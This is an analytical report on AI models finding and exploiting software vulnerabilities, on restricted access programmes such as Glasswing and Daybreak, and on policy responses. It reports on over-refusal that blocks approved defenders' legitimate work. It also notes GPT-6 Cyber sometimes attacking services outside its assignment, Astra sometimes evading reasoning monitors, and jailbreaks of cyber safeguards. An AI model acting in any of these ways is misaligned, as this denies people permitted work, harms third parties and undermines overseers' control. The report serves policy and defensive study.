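Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches in the spring suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. The number was low partly because the usual 90 days for maintainers to respond had barely begun. eWeek reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. Anthropic said a serious bug took about two weeks to fix on average, but if that average covers only the bugs already fixed, it leaves out the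 slowest ones.

Patching goes faster when the organisation that finds the flaws also owns the code. Google's recent run of Chrome fixes is one example, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems. Such companies don't have to persuade anyone that a report is genuine, and they can assign staff to the work, whereas many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

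In January 2027, Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for high and critical flaws to 30 days. One reason to do so is that other people with similar models may find the same flaw while it remains secret. But if a maintainer misses the shorter deadline and Anthropic publishes anyway, attackers will learn about a flaw that has no patch.

### How a patch can guide attackers

Even a prompt patch creates a risk for machines that have not yet installed it. In open-source software, anyone can compare the corrected code with the old version and see where the mistake was, and often what kind it was. An attacker targeting those machines then no longer has to search the whole program for it.

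This comparison used to take a specialist's time, but Anthropic's tests on Microsoft software showed that models can now do much of the work of exploiting known flaws. Google's analysts think attackers may find it easier to use AI on patches and announcements than to look for new flaws.

Google's figures fit this explanation. Attackers exploited an average of 10.5 vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days rose only from 8 to 11 a month, which means N-days rose from about 2.5 to about 7. August was an exception, with 22 zero-days.

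An AI agent from the company Hacktron found one of the exploited flaws, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. BeyondTrust released a patch in early February. Google saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of the announcement and five more groups within a week. The agent's discovery let customers protect themselves, but attackers also learned of a flaw that they might not have found on their own. Google does not appear to have evidence that these attackers used AI.

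Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready does not always work either. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026), details of two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites, leaked in October before the developers had finished their fixes. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attacks came four days before the patches and that mass attacks began soon after the patches came out.

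### The first criminal zero-day linked to AI

On 11 May 2026, Google announced that it had found criminals with a zero-day exploit, which it believed they had developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes this as the first such case Google has identified. Several prominent criminal groups were planning to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google and the developer of the vulnerable software intervened, which may have stopped the attack before it began.

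The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. The criminals would still have needed each victim's valid login details. The flaw was a logic bug, because the developers had written in an exception that relied on something it should not have.

Google's evidence that AI was involved comes mainly from how the script was written. It had far more explanatory comments than criminals normally write, along with detailed help menus and the tidy formatting of a programming textbook. It also gave the flaw an official-looking but invented severity score, a mistake typical of language models. From this, Google concluded with "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit.

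The evidence that AI wrote the script is much stronger than the evidence that it found the flaw. A person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script, and the comments in it would look the same. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* reports that John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told reporters the company had not yet determined whether AI had found the flaw. Google argues that models are good at noticing this type of logic bug, which fuzzers and static analysers tend to miss, but skilled people are also good at noticing it.

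Google has not named the tool or the criminals, so outsiders cannot examine the script. The company is confident that the model was neither its own Gemini nor Mythos. If so, withholding Mythos did not prevent this exploit.

Google's May report also describes attackers building their own scaffolds. Some experimented with an add-on that gives Claude's coding agent a collection of more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities, much as Fang, Bindu and colleagues gave their specialist agents documents about web flaws. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known vulnerabilities and test proofs of concept. Google does not report how much either method improved the attackers' results.

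A later attack used similar tools, though the suspects are linked to China and seem to have been spying rather than stealing money. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that, four days after the PHP patches, attackers combined the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw known since May. They took full control of 25 servers in four countries, including three in a network affiliated with the US government.

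The security company Dream found Claude Code installed on the attackers' systems, together with an AI hacking tool set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them. These traces make it likely that models helped with the programming, but they don't show how much of the attack the models carried out or whether the attackers could have managed without them.

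### A reporter with two free models

*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Greg Otto, a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, used two free models to find a real software flaw in six hours. The flaw was in a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 active installations. Otto got the idea from a talk by an OpenAI security executive about AI slop overwhelming open-source maintainers.

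Otto wanted a target that was widely used but less closely examined than Linux. Google's Gemini suggested WordPress plugins, which contain over 90% of known WordPress vulnerabilities, and then narrowed the choice to plugins that manage files. It then listed what to install and which parts of the code to look for, and explained unfamiliar terms.

Otto carried out these steps by hand, as tools would in an agent's loop, and did not understand some of them. This is close to A1 on Lbath and colleagues' scale of autonomy, where the system advises and a person performs every action. So a model can be useful to a beginner without acting autonomously.

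Patchstack, an outside organisation, confirmed the flaw within 24 hours of receiving the report. The flaw could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to a website. Otto doubted it would become as damaging as the PHP flaws.

This is one success on a fairly easy target. Otto writes about security for a living, whereas an ordinary beginner might not have known which targets were worthwhile or where to send the report. The result is also weak evidence about exploits, which are usually harder to write than a report. But the models were free and neither was a specialised security system, so Otto reasonably infers that thousands of other people could do the same, some of them with bad intentions.

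### Whether defenders or attackers gain

deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, argues that both sides will gain, but at different times. deSouza, a senior Google executive, expects developers eventually to build these models into their everyday work, which would make code harder to exploit than ever. Before that comes "a critical window of risk", while existing software still contains flaws that attackers can find with the same models.

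Developers have a lasting advantage because they can search their code before releasing it, as Google now does with Chrome, so some flaws never reach users. After release, one patch can protect everyone who installs it, and an attacker who loses an exploit has to find another flaw. This advantage grows only if developers remove flaws faster than they add them, and the repeated discoveries of flaws in curl show how long that can take.

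VulnCheck's exploitation figures for early 2026 are also encouraging. Attackers exploited about 1% of AI-discovered vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, and were no more likely to exploit these than other flaws, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*. By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Its researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that, for now, the leading models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

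These figures mostly cover flaws found by defenders, because a vulnerability is usually recorded as AI-discovered when a defender reports it and says so. Attackers who find a flaw with AI keep it secret, and even if they are caught, investigators may not be able to tell how they found it. The low rate therefore means that most of the defenders' published discoveries have not led to known attacks. It does not measure how often attackers find flaws themselves.

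The argument that attackers benefit first rests mostly on slow patching. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as an exploit works. Defenders have to review thousands of candidates, persuade a maintainer to act and avoid breaking the program, then wait, often for months, for users to install the patch. The rise in exploited N-days is the clearest sign that attackers are already taking advantage of this delay, although Google can only suggest that AI is the cause.

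Whether faster discovery helps defenders or attackers more probably depends on the software. Chrome has a large security team and updates itself, so its users quickly get fixes for the flaws that Google finds. Many of the servers exposed to the PHP flaws were running outdated versions, and faster discovery mostly means that attackers learn about more flaws in them.

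## Restricting access to cyber-capable models

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to give defenders a head start by controlling who can use their strongest models for security work. How well this works depends partly on how much of the ability to find vulnerabilities comes from the model rather than the scaffold.

### Who received Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to search their own products and open-source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per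 million output tokens.

Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else because the company had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. It expected other developers, some perhaps less careful, to build models with similar abilities soon.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications companies among them, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that new members had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general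 release, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either.

Access widened again in August, when Anthropic began offering the security abilities of the newer Mythos 5 through other companies' products. It also created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October, Anthropic reorganised access into three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

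| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Confirming vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to attacks |
| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on a company's systems, writing exploits |
| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

Glasswing's members move to the Specialized tier. Anthropic reviews applications for that tier together with the US government.

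Every tier includes the latest Mythos models, and the tiers differ in which requests the safeguards block. An independent bug hunter with a paid plan can apply for Defense access with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Six months earlier, only about 50 organisations had access to a Mythos model. Anthropic now relies much less on limiting the number of users, and more on checking identities, storing users' data and watching for misuse.

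### Daybreak and Patch the Planet

OpenAI launched Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, in May 2026. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak* describes three levels of access, the most permissive of which offered GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that two tiers for approved people and organisations replaced these levels in August. Daybreak Blue provides general models without the usual external filters, while Daybreak Red provides models trained for security work, at that time GPT-5.6-Cyber.

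OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber on requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, so nearly all of its refusals came from the model's own training. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

The specialised model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym but did worse on ExploitBench under the standard turn limit and on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. Much of the benefit of Red access therefore came from fewer refusals.

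OpenAI verifies users' identities, monitors their work and requires hardware security keys for individual accounts. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a programme that also lets security companies use the models for their customers.

Patch the Planet, which began in June, gives open-source maintainers human help along with the models. Engineers from Trail of Bits review every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it, then help write patches and tests. The first participants included curl, Python and Go. OpenAI reported hundreds of security issues and dozens of accepted patches across 19 projects.

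A head start can let defenders fix a flaw before others exploit it. GPT-5.5 found a Firefox flaw during OpenAI's safety tests, and Mozilla patched it two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. According to OpenAI, the patch led contestants to withdraw five of the six registered Firefox entries. If all five relied on that flaw, the patch made their exploits useless.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber further, initially offering it only to selected Red customers. The Hacker News reports that, in tests without additional safety prompts, the model avoided attacking services outside its assignment in 99.93% of cases, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. This behavior matters because checking customers' identities does not stop an agent from attacking the wrong system on its own.

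### What the "Critical" finding required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous cyber ability. One of them, "High", applies to a model that removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases such a model.

A model is "Critical" if it can either find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from beginning to end, given only a general goal. At this level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and the framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified the standards those safeguards must meet.

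On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an upcoming general model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

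On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Because the training data might have contained answers to ExploitBench, the company had built a new test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. During this test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained root access on a hardened operating system.

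OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced security functions limited to a small group of testers at first. The "Critical" rating led to a delay and added safeguards, but did not prevent general release. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the delay amounted to the halt that the framework requires, because some smaller training runs continued under stricter controls. OpenAI wrote the rule, assessed the evidence and decided that its safeguards were sufficient. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was already rewriting the framework in August.

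The safeguards improved but still fail in some cases. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which word requests to get past safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also relies on monitors that read the model's written reasoning, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade them when testers told it to.

### The case that restrictions miss the system

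Riegler and colleagues argue that these policies focus on the wrong thing. Their experiment with planted flaws found that handmade tools accounted for nearly all of the results. They point out that a test measures a model together with its scaffold and the scoring method, yet governments and companies treat the result as a property of the model. Someone who cannot get the restricted model may be able to achieve much of the same ability with a better scaffold.

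Riegler and colleagues draw their strongest support from AgentFlow, another team's system that automatically redesigns a group of agents and keeps the changes that help. They report that AgentFlow used an open-weight model to find ten zero-days in a major browser, and that the browser's developer confirmed all ten. Two were critical flaws that could let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. The search used 192 graphics processors for a week, or about 32,000 processor-hours, which is expensive for a hobbyist but affordable for a government or a large criminal group.

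They also cite a dispute from June 2026. A US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Settling the dispute would have required measuring how much the restricted model added to what people could already do. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its researchers tested Anthropic's safeguards.

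Anthropic has since drafted a scale for such cases that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 0 if public tools in an equivalent scaffold can achieve the same result in a reasonable time without extra expert help.

Riegler and colleagues want anyone who builds a scaffold and reports or relies on its results to assess what the whole system can do. EU law does not clearly assign that duty to anyone. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used in the original training. Building a scaffold uses no training compute, so it does not meet this threshold.

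The best reply, based on the same evidence about scaffolds, is that a developer's tests show only what a model can do with the developer's own prompts and tools, and outsiders with a better scaffold may get more out of it. If the developer cannot know the upper limit of the model's abilities, withholding it is a sensible precaution. Riegler and colleagues accept this reasoning and call restrictions necessary but not sufficient.

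Good scaffolds also take expertise to build, so restricting access may stop ordinary criminals even if it does not stop governments. Riegler and colleagues answer that the policies mainly target well-resourced groups, which have that expertise, and that anyone can use a scaffold once somebody publishes it.

Comparisons that kept the scaffold fixed suggest that restricting access to models delays exploits more than discoveries. In OpenAI's Linux harness, the newer model exploited several times as many flaws as the older one, whereas AISLE found real vulnerabilities with small, cheap models. An attacker without the best model can probably still find flaws, but will turn fewer of them into working attacks.

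### How much time a restriction buys

Restrictions become much less effective once a model of similar ability is free to download. Its developer can no longer monitor users, withdraw the model or stop people from removing its safeguards. A restriction therefore delays widespread access roughly until such a model is released.

*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measures the delay using the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

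In July, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks, but only a model nearly seven months old on a long simulated attack. The gap may be wider for exploits. In the summer, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported a wider gap on exploits for Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model.

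These estimates probably overstate the delay for an attacker with a good scaffold. AISI did not try to get the best possible results from the open models and says it may have slightly underestimated them. On CyberGym, depthfirst's specially built system once did about as well as the next generation of Claude, so a good scaffold can make up for several months of model progress.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. Moonshot released the weights in November, seven months after Anthropic announced the weaker Mythos Preview. This gave maintainers a head start, but it was too short for most of the repairs. By the end of November, they had patched only about 12% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported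 to them.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) had concluded by June that restrictions no longer mattered much. That goes too far, because a browser that updates itself every few weeks can receive many fixes in seven months. But even patches are risky when open models can use them to write exploits. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. They did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

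### Removing attack material from training

Developers of open-weight models cannot control access after release, but they can try to make the model less useful to attackers. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This doubled the model's failure rate, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the removal erased about a sixth of the improvement.

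Much of a model's cyber ability apparently comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot had no reason to remove. Anthropic's results with Opus 5 suggested the same, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests even after the removal.

Removing material from the training data may still be worthwhile, because it is probably harder to undo than trained refusals. AISI notes that people with a model's weights can often reverse such refusals easily. To undo the removal, they would have to collect the missing material and train the model on it, although much of it is public. They could also supply some of it through a scaffold.

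### Defenders who meet refusals

The restrictions also hinder the defenders they are supposed to help. Many defenders have encountered high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Even approved researchers complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. OpenAI trained the model's successor partly in response.

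The safeguards launched with Astra are a new source of interruptions. OpenAI warned that they might mistake legitimate work for misuse, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a program using the model through the API stops. A search for vulnerabilities could fail this way after hours of work.

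Anthropic likewise warns that approved users may still have permitted work blocked. Processing applications for its Red Team tier has taken longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Small firms must provide evidence such as certified testers and a recent client reference, which a new company may not have.

An attacker who uses an open-weight model avoids these restrictions. As those models improve, each mistaken refusal hinders defenders more than attackers. Riegler and colleagues add that access controls make it harder for outsiders to check AI companies' claims, because researchers may need permission from the company whose model they want to test.

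### Rules that bind the companies

The access tiers and the "Critical" threshold are the companies' own policies. The clearest legal obligations come from the EU's AI Act. Its rules for the most powerful general models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand information, test a model and, if necessary, restrict its availability. A restriction could work against a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it could not recall copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

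The Act's separate requirement that "high-risk" AI systems withstand deliberate manipulation won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it does not define how much resistance is enough.

The June US export-control order was binding but lasted less than three weeks. The government lifted it on condition that Anthropic look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. Earlier in June, hours after Anthropic announced Glasswing's expansion, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security that CyberScoop described as scaled back.
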